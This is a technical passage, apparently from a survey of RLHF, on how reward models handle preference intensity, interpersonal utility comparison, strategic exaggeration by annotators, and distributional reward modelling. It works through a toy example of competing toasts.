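Annotators may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to put a number on either. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, build a training method on this question. One of the enthusiasts, for example, would report a stronger preference for D over S than for S over F. The score gap in the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

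$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta r_{\text{stronger}} - \Delta r_{\text{weaker}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the score of the preferred output minus the score of the other. Training treats the gap for the weaker preference as a fixed number, since otherwise it could lower the penalty by reversing that preference. This method doesn't require anyone to choose a margin for "slightly better".

Chittepu and colleagues got their labels from language models rather than people. In their more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, using a sample of 5,000. A reward model rated the answers of a chatbot trained on these judgments above those of an ordinary chatbot 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a chatbot trained with margins from numerical scores. The chatbot trained on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments was no better than the ordinary one at predicting held-out choices.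 Whether human annotators can judge preference strength reliably in this way is still unknown.

Developers may be able to use response times to rank preferences by strength, without asking annotators anything extra. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. But response times also depend on how fast someone reads and how long the texts are, so a slow reader with a strong preference can take longer than a fast reader with a weak one.

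ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, deals with this by comparing times only within groups, such as the choices of a single annotator. Suppose that an enthusiast takes two seconds to choose D over F, three to choose D over S and eight to choose S over F. The method ranks the three preferences in that order and adds an imaginary fourth item with a strength of 0 at the bottom. If $s_j$ is the score gap for the item in place $j$, the probability of the whole ranking is

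$$P = \prod_{j} \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k \ge j} e^{s_k}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that an item comes first among those not yet placed. Training raises the probability of the observed ranking, so it pushes all three gaps above 0 and makes the gap between D and S larger than the gap between S and F. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability, $e^{s}/(e^{s}+1)$, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

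In simulations where groups responded at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. A method that predicted response times directly and ignored differences in speed did worse than Bradley-Terry, which doesn't use response times. ResponseRank lost most of its advantage when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked everyone's choices together instead of within each group.

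The results on real data were less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, using three measures of preference strength, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Response times didn't improve accuracy, but the MultiPref annotators also had to fill in reasons and several other ratings, which may have hidden any link between response time and preference strength. Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The only large gain, 3.0 points, came from ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed.

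Agreement helps find pairs where one response is plainly better, but it is a bad measure of intensity when tastes differ. All the toast readers prefer S to F by one point, so four annotators would always agree. Readers' preferences between D and S average 3.2 points in strength, but four randomly chosen readers would agree only about 16% of the time. A method that ranks pairs by agreement would therefore rank the preference between D and S as weaker, which is the mistake strength labels were supposed to correct.

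Response times and annotators' own labels avoid this problem because ResponseRank compares each person's choices only with that person's other choices. For the same reason, they don't show whether one person cares more than another.

### Labels that don't reflect a stable preference

All these methods assume that people already have a preference of some strength when they start to answer, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people give opinions on questions they have never thought about, and may give a different opinion a few months later. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Some people will choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

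Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two datasets that used a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful various requests were. The researchers found cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical items, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Scores were inconsistent in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms, where the matches were looser. One person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, and that of a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

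In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and answer were exactly the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these involved content nobody would have a real opinion about, such as a greeting. In another 14, people seemed to weigh different considerations each time. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent.

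The evidence is strongest against scoring single outputs, because a person has to remember what a score of 50 meant last time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier, especially when one is clearly better. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. The unstable scores therefore didn't simply scatter around each person's true opinion, so a regression could miss the right average even with many scores.

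The verdicts that remain after filtering are not necessarily more accurate. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They also found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent, so developers can't screen people in advance. They can, however, show annotators a small share of the items twice. If the 40 enthusiasts score D at 10 again a month later, developers have much more reason to give those scores their full weight.

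## Adding up intensities across people, and the incentive to exaggerate

An enthusiast who scores D at 10 today and again next month is consistent, but that doesn't show that their 10 reflects as strong a preference as another reader's 10. Some people give a 10 to anything pleasant, while others save it for the best thing they read all year. Even if two readers both reserve it for the best toast they can imagine, a good toast may matter far more to one than to the other.

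Adding a constant to one reader's scores doesn't affect which toast has the highest average, because every toast rises equally. Stretching the scores can. Let $w$ be the worth of one point on an enthusiast's scale, counted in points on the scale of the other 60 readers. D then has a higher total than S if

$$40 \times 5 \times w > 60 \times 2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w > 0.6$$

Averaging the raw scores amounts to setting $w$ at 1. The scores themselves can't show whether that is right.

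### Can anyone compare two people's satisfaction?

The British economist Lionel Robbins thought that no observation could show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. In *Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) wrote that if observers disagree about which of two things A prefers, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim to be more satisfied and neither has access to the other's mind. Robbins thought examining their blood wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't measure satisfaction.

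Robbins accepted that people make these comparisons every day, and that a society may treat its members as equally capable of satisfaction, for convenience or on moral grounds. But he objected to calling this science. He thought that if someone claimed members of their own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could be indignant but couldn't prove them wrong. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a 1938 reply to another economist, he called the practical implications of their differences very slender. On this view, a developer may still choose a value for $w$ but shouldn't present it as a measurement.

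John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, thought that Robbins and others had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. People's tastes differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If the same psychological laws connect these causes to enjoyment in everyone, there is a fact about which friend would enjoy the concert most, even though we know the laws poorly. We should expect mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but they don't make the comparisons meaningless.

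Harsanyi argues for averaging by imagining a person who judges a situation as if he or she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. He concludes, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, that this person, if rational, would rank situations by the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. Someone with a 40% chance of being an enthusiast and a 60% chance of being one of the others would expect 5.8 from D and 5.0 from S. But that person has to put the enthusiasts' 10 and the others' 3 on one scale before averaging them, so the argument depends on a value of $w$ that it doesn't provide.

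Harsanyi also proved a theorem that Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use to justify adding utilities in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If a group's preferences obey the usual axioms of rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The same gap remains, because the theorem doesn't establish that the weights are equal. Critics including Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls also objected to the utilities themselves, arguing that utilities derived from gambles express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

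Harsanyi considers a group of people who claim to greatly enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art that leaves an observer cold despite his best efforts to appreciate it. He concedes that the observer may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves, but adds that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. A developer deciding whether a chatbot should write poems, jokes and irreverent toasts, however, will face them constantly.

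Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses a natural unit to defend comparisons between people. The unit is Francis Edgeworth's just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If everyone's smallest noticeable improvement counts equally, $w$ depends on how many such steps each reader perceives between S and D. A developer who infers utilities from noisy choices and assumes the same choice sharpness $\eta$ for everyone is doing something similar. Both approaches give extra weight to people who notice finer differences. Arthur Pigou warns in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that satisfaction isn't always proportional to the intensity of desire, so someone may badly want the irreverent toast and then not enjoy it much.

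### How precise the comparison has to be

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) reports that the impossibility remains if the rule also uses the size of each person's preferences but can't compare them between people. It disappears once the rule can use comparisons between people, even if they show only who is better off and not by how much. So a developer with a dataset full of reliable intensity labels still has to choose $w$.

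That decision can be rough. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans, even though nobody can compare their feelings exactly. A rough estimate is also enough for some of the toast comparisons. S beats F for any value of $w$, because everyone prefers it. D beats F if $w$ is above 0.25. The cruel toast, H, loses to S unless a point matters less than 0.3 times as much to the 40 readers H hurts as to the 60 it amuses. Only the choice between D and S needs a more precise estimate. Adding favors D if we are confident that $w$ lies between 0.7 and 1.5, but it can't settle the choice if we can only say that $w$ lies between 0.3 and 3.

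Sen also doubts that feelings are always the right thing to compare. People who have long lived with hardship may lower their desires to match, so a low-income student who never expected to go to college might express only mild interest in the Pell Grant. A developer could instead compare how much the information would improve each student's access to education, which doesn't depend on how strongly the student reacts to a chatbot's answer.

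### Rescaling each reader's scores

Engineers usually normalize mismatched scales by putting everyone's scores on the same range or giving them the same spread. The result in the toast example depends on which method they choose.

| Method | D | S | F | Implied $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Each reader's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
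| Each reader's mean subtracted, then divided by that reader's standard deviation | −0.18 | 0.53 | −0.36 | 0.31 |

After rescaling, an enthusiast scores D at 1, S at 0.17 and F at 0, while each of the others scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5. An enthusiast's original scores span six points and the others' span two, so each of the enthusiast's original points now counts a third as much as one of theirs. The rescaled averages for D and F equal their Borda scores. With two outputs, rescaling leaves only the vote, because every reader who isn't indifferent gives one output 1 and the other 0.

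Rescaling everyone's scores to the same range is the right correction if the 60 readers are cautious scorers who avoid the ends of the scale, but it gives their preferences too much weight if they care less which toast they hear. The scores look the same in either case. Applied to the college-admissions chatbot, rescaling would give a student who could lose a college education the same range as a student who finds a paragraph slightly irrelevant.

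The result also depends on what else people score. Suppose every reader also scores two more toasts, and they all give one a 0 and the other a 10. Everyone's range then runs from 0 to 10, so rescaling only divides the scores by ten, and D wins by 0.58 to 0.50. A developer could separate cautious scoring from mild preferences by asking everyone to score a few outputs that probably matter about equally to all of them. Someone who gives those outputs a narrow range of scores is probably a cautious scorer. The method works only if the outputs do matter about equally to everyone. Judging that also requires comparing preferences between people, though perhaps the comparison is easier than it is for D and S.

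### Dollars as a common scale

Expressing preference intensity in dollars gives all labellers the same unit, and Whitfill and Slocum argue that money offers a natural calibration across them. But a dollar may matter much less to a rich person than to a poor one.

Suppose each enthusiast would pay $5 to have D instead of S, and the other 60 readers are three times as rich. If a dollar matters a third as much to them, they would each pay $6 to avoid a loss of two points. The enthusiasts would offer $200 in total and the others $360, so S wins although nobody's feelings about the toasts have changed. Under these assumptions, S wins whenever the 60 readers are more than 1.67 times as rich. The problem is worse in the Pell Grant case, because the students who most need the information have the least money to offer for it.

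A developer could correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. But that correction assumes that a rich person values an extra dollar less than a poor person does. Robbins accepted that each person values extra income less as their own income rises, but he argued that this conclusion about rich and poor people doesn't follow. Most people would probably accept the conclusion anyway, as a moral assumption or a reasonable guess about psychology. Either way, the developer is again comparing people's satisfaction directly.

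### When exaggeration pays

These averages assume that everyone reports honestly. If the 60 readers who dislike D learn that the highest average wins, they can score it 0 instead of 3. D's average then falls from 5.8 to 4.0, and S wins with 5.0. Only 27 of them need to do this for S to win. The enthusiasts can respond by scoring S at 0, which lowers its average to 3.0, and the others can then raise their scores for S to 10. Once everyone uses only the ends of the scale, D averages 4.0 and S averages 6.0. These are the shares each would get in an ordinary vote, multiplied by ten, so the scores no longer show how strongly readers feel.

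A bounded scale at least limits how much one person can shift the total, whereas stated dollar amounts have no upper limit. If each enthusiast reports $5 and each of the others $2, D leads by $80, and one reader can reverse the result alone by claiming that S is worth $83 more than D.

Discarding intensity doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ordinary reward learning follows Borda's rule, so it has the same well-known weakness to strategic voting. In the earlier set with three weaker irreverent toasts, D beat S by a Borda score of 0.76 to 0.68. If the 60 readers pretend in ordinary comparisons to prefer the weaker toasts to D, its score drops to 0.40 and S wins. Fourteen of them are enough to make S win, about half as many as it takes with scores from 0 to 10.

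Noisy choices also give annotators a way to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if annotators' choices follow the logistic formula, any annotator can gain by labelling as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and that more exaggeration always helps a little more. At $\eta = 5$, the 60 readers choose D over S 27% of the time, and D wins 53% of all comparisons. If they choose S every time, D's share falls to 37%. It seems harsh to call this dishonest, because the readers have only stopped making choices they would regard as slips.

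Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in the same paper that the incentive disappears if annotators always choose the option they prefer. This is consistent with the Borda example because the result applies to a different kind of model. Their model chooses between two options in the same proportions as the annotators did, which is on average the same as asking a random annotator each time. A false answer about one pair then doesn't help the annotator on other pairs. When developers tune a chatbot hard towards the highest reward, it picks an overall winner, so lying about the weaker toasts can change what it writes.

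### Rules that resist exaggeration, and what they cost

Replacing the mean with the median removes much of the benefit of exaggerating. The median score is 3 for D, 5 for S and 4 for F, so S wins, and the 60 readers gain nothing by lowering D further. In majority judgment, an election method by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, voters give each candidate a grade such as "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. Exaggeration can still help someone whose honest grade for a rival is above the rival's median, because a lower grade may reduce that median.

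The drawback of the median is that it ignores how far anyone is from the middle. A median rule would reject the divisive toast D, which average utility favours, because its median would be 3 even if the enthusiasts valued it at 1,000. The cruel toast, which average utility rejects, has a median of 6 because 60 readers score it at 6, so it would beat S despite the 40 readers who score it at 0.

Developers could instead give everyone the same number of points to spend. On a single decision this changes little, since people put all their points on their favourite and the result is a vote. Over many decisions, a reader who spends heavily on toasts has fewer points left for formatting, so exaggerating on one issue means losing influence on others. But if influence rises in proportion to points, people usually do best by putting all their points on the issue where they help them most. The totals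 then show what people care about most, but not how much more they care about it than about other issues.

In quadratic voting, which Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl analysed and promoted, the cost in credits is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and five cost 25. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so someone who cares two and a half times as much buys about two and a half times as many votes. If readers buy one vote per point at stake, the enthusiasts buy 5 each and the others 2, and D wins by 200 votes to 120. This assumes that everyone thinks a vote has the same chance of changing the outcome. The rich have more influence if people buy credits with money. An equal allowance avoids this, but it gives people with more at stake overall no more influence than anyone else, as normalization does. Fake accounts are also a serious problem, because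 five votes cost 25 credits from one account and only 5 from five accounts.

Payments can discourage exaggeration more directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes proposals to tune language models using Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rules, which charge people for the harm their reports do to everyone else. The reader who falsely claimed $83 would owe $82, the net value of D to the other 99 readers, for an outcome worth $2 to him. The rules require real payments, and they keep the bias towards the rich because they rely on willingness to pay.

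Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider payments often impractical and look for a training method that resists manipulation without them. In one example, there are two labellers and two features, which could be wit and warmth. The first labeller values only wit and the second only warmth. Output $a$ has half a unit of each, and output $b$ has three-quarters of a unit of wit and no warmth. With honest reports, $a$ wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes wit, the apparent total for $a$ falls to 0.5, so $b$ wins. He gains a quarter of a unit and the other labeller loses half. They show that, in the worst case, a single labeller can make the trained model almost worthless to the group by overstating a preference about something nobody cares about.

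They also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, in which no labeller can ever gain by misreporting. With $k$ labellers, every such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose from the same two options. The first kind of rule does very badly when everyone else wants the opposite of what that voter wants, and the second when nobody values either option.

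Their proposed method reduces the gain from lying but doesn't eliminate it. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature, takes the median across labellers for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeller, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided that the comparisons cover the possible outputs well. The model also approaches the best average utility as labellers and data increase. This second guarantee requires the median to approach the mean, which doesn't happen when a minority has much stronger feelings than the majority. If the toast readers differ mainly in how much they like irreverence, the median reader is one of the 60 and the method chooses S. The second guarantee also assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently,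 for example by adding wit without losing warmth.

Choosing a reader at random and writing that reader's favourite toast is also strategyproof, since nobody gains by lying about a favourite. It would produce D 40% of the time and S 60% of the time, for an average utility of 5.32, between S's 5.0 and D's 5.8. D's supporters would get their favourite some of the time, without anyone measuring how strongly they feel. But if S were the only alternative to the cruel toast, the same rule would produce the cruel toast 60% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model can reproduce such a lottery's average effects exactly or as closely as developers like. They also prove that the lottery can lose almost all of the achievable utility when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposing one.

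They found no sign of that bad case in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the lottery lost only a limited share of the best achievable utility. This is some reassurance that intense minorities don't dominate such decisions. But they estimated each person's preferences by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that person's choices, so their measure of how strong a preference is partly reflects how consistently the person chose. They also reduced each chatbot answer to 15 features, which could hide a strong feeling about a particular joke.

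### Paid annotators and public feedback

These theorems show that people could gain by misreporting, but they don't show that people actually misreport. A paid annotator usually has little reason to do so, because the work is one job among many, the annotator may never use the finished chatbot, and the employer checks the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

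Under such a contract, the safest strategy is to guess what the checker would choose. An enthusiast who expects the researchers to prefer S has a reason to mark S as better, and then no rule can count the preference for D. This misreporting makes people look more alike, whereas exaggeration makes them look further apart. Some payment schemes try to prevent it. Bayesian truth serum, for example, asks people to predict others' answers as well as give their own, and rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. A single labeller can also have more influence in a small workforce. Only five people supplied Whitfill and Slocum's dollar amounts, so one determined labeller could have shifted a large part of the data.

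Public feedback is easier to manipulate. A company may want a chatbot to recommend its products, and a political group may want its views to sound like common sense. Both care about the finished model, can recruit supporters or open extra accounts, and have no employer checking their answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, so developers who publish their rule for accountability also make it easier to exploit. Even when nobody lies, people with strong feelings are more likely to click a feedback button. Sen similarly points out that people who don't vote in an election have no direct influence on it, but that a judgment about social welfare should still include their interests.

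*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should reduce the influence of people who click at random, but it would also reduce the influence of anyone whose taste differs from the standard used to decide which model is better. If the better model writes conventional toasts, the 40 enthusiasts would look like careless annotators. Someone who wants to promote a single product could also earn a high weight by answering honestly about everything else, then use that weight to favor the product.

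## Reward models that predict a spread of reactions

A developer who wants to use an average, a median or a lottery needs to know how people's reactions to an output vary. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores with a probability for each, so it could give toast D some chance of a 10 and a larger chance of a 3. Researchers have tried to learn these distributions from ordinary comparisons without knowing who made them.

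### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two methods for predicting a range of values for each output, which they call distributional preference learning. In both, the model predicts whether people will prefer output $a$ to output $b$ by drawing one value from each output's range and checking which is higher. Training adjusts the ranges until the results match the comparisons people made.

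In the mean-and-variance version, every range is a normal distribution, or bell curve. The neural network gives each output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead of a single score. The difference between two normal draws is also normal, so the penalty when someone chooses $a$ over $b$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. It is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, so the main change from the Bradley-Terry formula is the division. Suppose $a$'s mean is 1 point higher than $b$'s. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that $a$ wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. A close vote can therefore mean either that two outputs have similar scores or that reactions to them vary a lot.

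A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show two camps. The categorical version can. It fixes a row of possible values in advance, and the network predicts a probability for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If $p_i(a)$ is the probability that $a$ has the $i$-th value, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Big(\sum_{i>j} p_i(a)\,p_j(b) + \tfrac12 \sum_{i} p_i(a)\,p_i(b)\Big)$$

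The first sum is the chance that $a$ draws the higher value, and the second counts half of the ties.

Either version can report how much of the variation in people's reactions depends on the output and how much depends on something the data don't record:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the means across outputs, and $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ is the average variance of reactions to a single output. For the readers' true values of the three toasts, these are 0.54 and 3.92, so $r^2$ is 0.12. The choice of toast explains only about an eighth of the variation in how much readers value the toast they hear.

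In the earlier simulation, opinion split over outputs numbered 0.8 and above, and both versions correctly gave those outputs wide ranges. A second test used Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of these comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model wasn't given the criterion but could at first infer it from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

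With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict, since $r^2$ was lowest for the combined labels. A single value means little on its own, because 0.53 came from combined labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. A standard reward model preferred a harmful response in 25.1% of test cases, and scoring answers by a low point in the predicted range cut this to 13.4%.

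This is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict between two sets of instructions. It is weaker evidence about people with different tastes, because GPT-3.5 supplied many of the labels and agreed with human annotators only 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

### Why D still ranks below S

A wide range doesn't help D in the mean-and-variance version. $\Phi$ is above one half only when its argument is positive, so a model that correctly predicts that D wins 40% of its comparisons with S must give D a lower mean than S. With the true figures (a mean of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 3.4 for D, and a mean of 5 with no spread for S), the model would predict that D wins 59% of the time. Training would correct this error by lowering D's mean, to about 4.1 if the other figures stayed the same.

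A bell curve has the same mean and median, but D's mean is far above its median. The model has to turn a count of votes into a mean, so it can't represent the difference between the two.

The mean-and-variance version can fit all three pairs almost perfectly, whereas the Bradley-Terry model had to compromise between them. It can give S and F nearly equal means with almost no spread, and set D's mean about a quarter of D's standard deviation below both. D then wins 40% of the time against each, and S nearly always beats F, which matches the readers' choices. This fit ranks D last, although D has the highest average utility and the Bradley-Terry model ranked it above F. The cruel toast, which 60% of readers prefer to S, gets a higher mean than S.

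The spread does show which toast is divisive. Everyone agrees about S and F, so the model can fit the split votes only by giving D a wide range. If annotators had compared only D and S, the model couldn't have identified which of the two was divisive.

The categorical version can represent D's two camps, but comparisons don't show where S lies between them. Both of these arrangements predict all three pairs perfectly:

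| | D | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | 60% on the lowest value, 40% on the highest | third lowest | second lowest |
| Mean score | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Second arrangement | 60% on the lowest value, 40% on the highest | second highest | third highest |
| Mean score | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

D is the best toast in the first arrangement and the worst in the second, but both arrangements get the same penalty. Where training ends up depends on two things unrelated to how readers feel: where it starts, and a small bonus that Siththaranjan and colleagues add for spreading probability over the values, which keeps training stable.

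The spacing of the values is also an assumption, because the penalty depends only on which value is higher. If a developer moved the top value from 1 to 3, every predicted comparison would stay the same, but D's mean would rise to 1.20 and D would come first in both arrangements. Mild disagreements may also look extreme. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes how training a similar model on pairs pushes chosen answers towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom. An answer that some people choose and others reject is pushed towards both ends, even if nobody has a strong preference.

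Both versions draw the two values independently, as if one person had judged $a$ and someone else $b$. Suppose every reader slightly prefers D to a near-copy of D. D then wins every comparison, but a model that correctly predicts both camps' reactions to both toasts gives D only a 76% chance of winning, because some of its draws pair an enthusiast's value for the copy with an opponent's value for D. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by assuming that people react to similar answers in similar ways. They estimate how similar the reactions are from the share of annotators who call the pair a tie.

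They also train on graded marks. In their mean-and-variance model, a difference in value of less than half a point counts as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model predicts how many annotators give each mark. This does help D. If the 40 enthusiasts mark D as significantly better and the other 60 readers mark S as slightly better, the best fit puts D's mean about half a point above S's. But, as with the strength labels discussed earlier, the result depends on the choice of cutoffs.

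Zhang and colleagues compared these models on data from annotators who actually disagreed. The first two columns of numbers show results on the earlier test of distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, where guessing scores 50%. The last two show how often each model correctly predicted an annotator's choice.

| Reward model | Split pairs, MultiPref | Split pairs, HelpSteer2 | Choices, MultiPref | Choices, HelpSteer2 |
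|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 45.8% | 48.2% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean and variance, plain comparisons | 54.9% | 57.3% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, graded marks | 61.5% | 58.2% | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Categories, ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 64.8% | – | 65.9% |

The second row shows the loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. It detects disagreement only slightly better than chance and makes the model considerably less accurate. Training on graded marks avoids that drop in accuracy. The best detector was trained on ratings of single responses. It measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted chance of a 1 by the predicted chance of a 5. That formula would miss D if the readers who dislike it gave it a 2, because the product would be zero.

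### Two quality thresholds per output

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the mean-and-variance model has no natural unit. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Annotators only compare answers to the same prompt with each other, so in principle each prompt could have its own unit. If so, a developer couldn't use the standard deviations to judge whether toasts divide people more than tax advice does.

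Their remedy is to ask two more questions about each output, namely whether its value reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it reaches a higher one $\tau_2$. This is much like marking it bad, acceptable or good. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of people say yes, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with that share below it, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

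Suppose 80% of people put an output at 4 or above, and 40% put it at 6 or above. Then $z_1$ is 0.84 and $z_2$ is −0.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.83 and a mean of about 5.54. One threshold wouldn't be enough to determine both. If we knew only that 80% of people put the output at 4 or above, the mean could be 4.84 with a standard deviation of 1, or 5.68 with a standard deviation of 2.

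The training loss combines the usual penalty for mispredicting comparisons with a penalty for mispredicting threshold labels. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets, so extra comparisons can't make up for too few threshold labels. In their simulations, where every output's values actually followed a bell curve, the method recovered both quantities, while training on comparisons alone did not.

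D's values don't follow a bell curve. The same 40 readers put it above 4 and above 6, so $z_1$ equals $z_2$ and the formula divides by zero. If two of the other readers valued D at 5 instead of 3, the shares would be 42% and 40%, and the formula would give a standard deviation of 39 and a mean of −3.9, on a scale that starts at 0. Real training would give a less extreme estimate, since the same network has to fit many other labels, but it would still underestimate D's mean. It would overestimate the mean for the cruel toast, which 60% of readers value at 6 and the rest at 0. More thresholds would solve this, because with enough of them the labels become ordinary ratings, which a developer can average without assuming a bell curve.

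Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. In one of these, PersonalLLM, the votes come from ten reward models instead of people. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for their smallest model, which has a billion parameters.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance, comparisons only | With thresholds, labels from Skywork | With thresholds, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
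|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

Thresholds helped on all four datasets, but substantially only on MultiPref, where the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the gain over Bradley-Terry with Skywork's labels was 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. With an eight-billion-parameter model, Skywork's labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 72.6% to 82.9% for MultiPref and from 87.1% to 88.0% for HelpSteer2.

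Public preference datasets rarely include threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, rather than from the people who disagreed. They set the thresholds so that a quarter of answers fell below the lower one and a quarter above the higher one. Each answer got a single verdict from a single judge, so the reward model learned how often that judge would pass answers of a given kind rather than how many people would.

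Skywork's reward model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above the models trained on its labels. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using labels from a stronger model. Giving the Bradley-Terry model the same extra information would have been a fairer test of whether modelling the spread matters.

### Ensembles of reward functions

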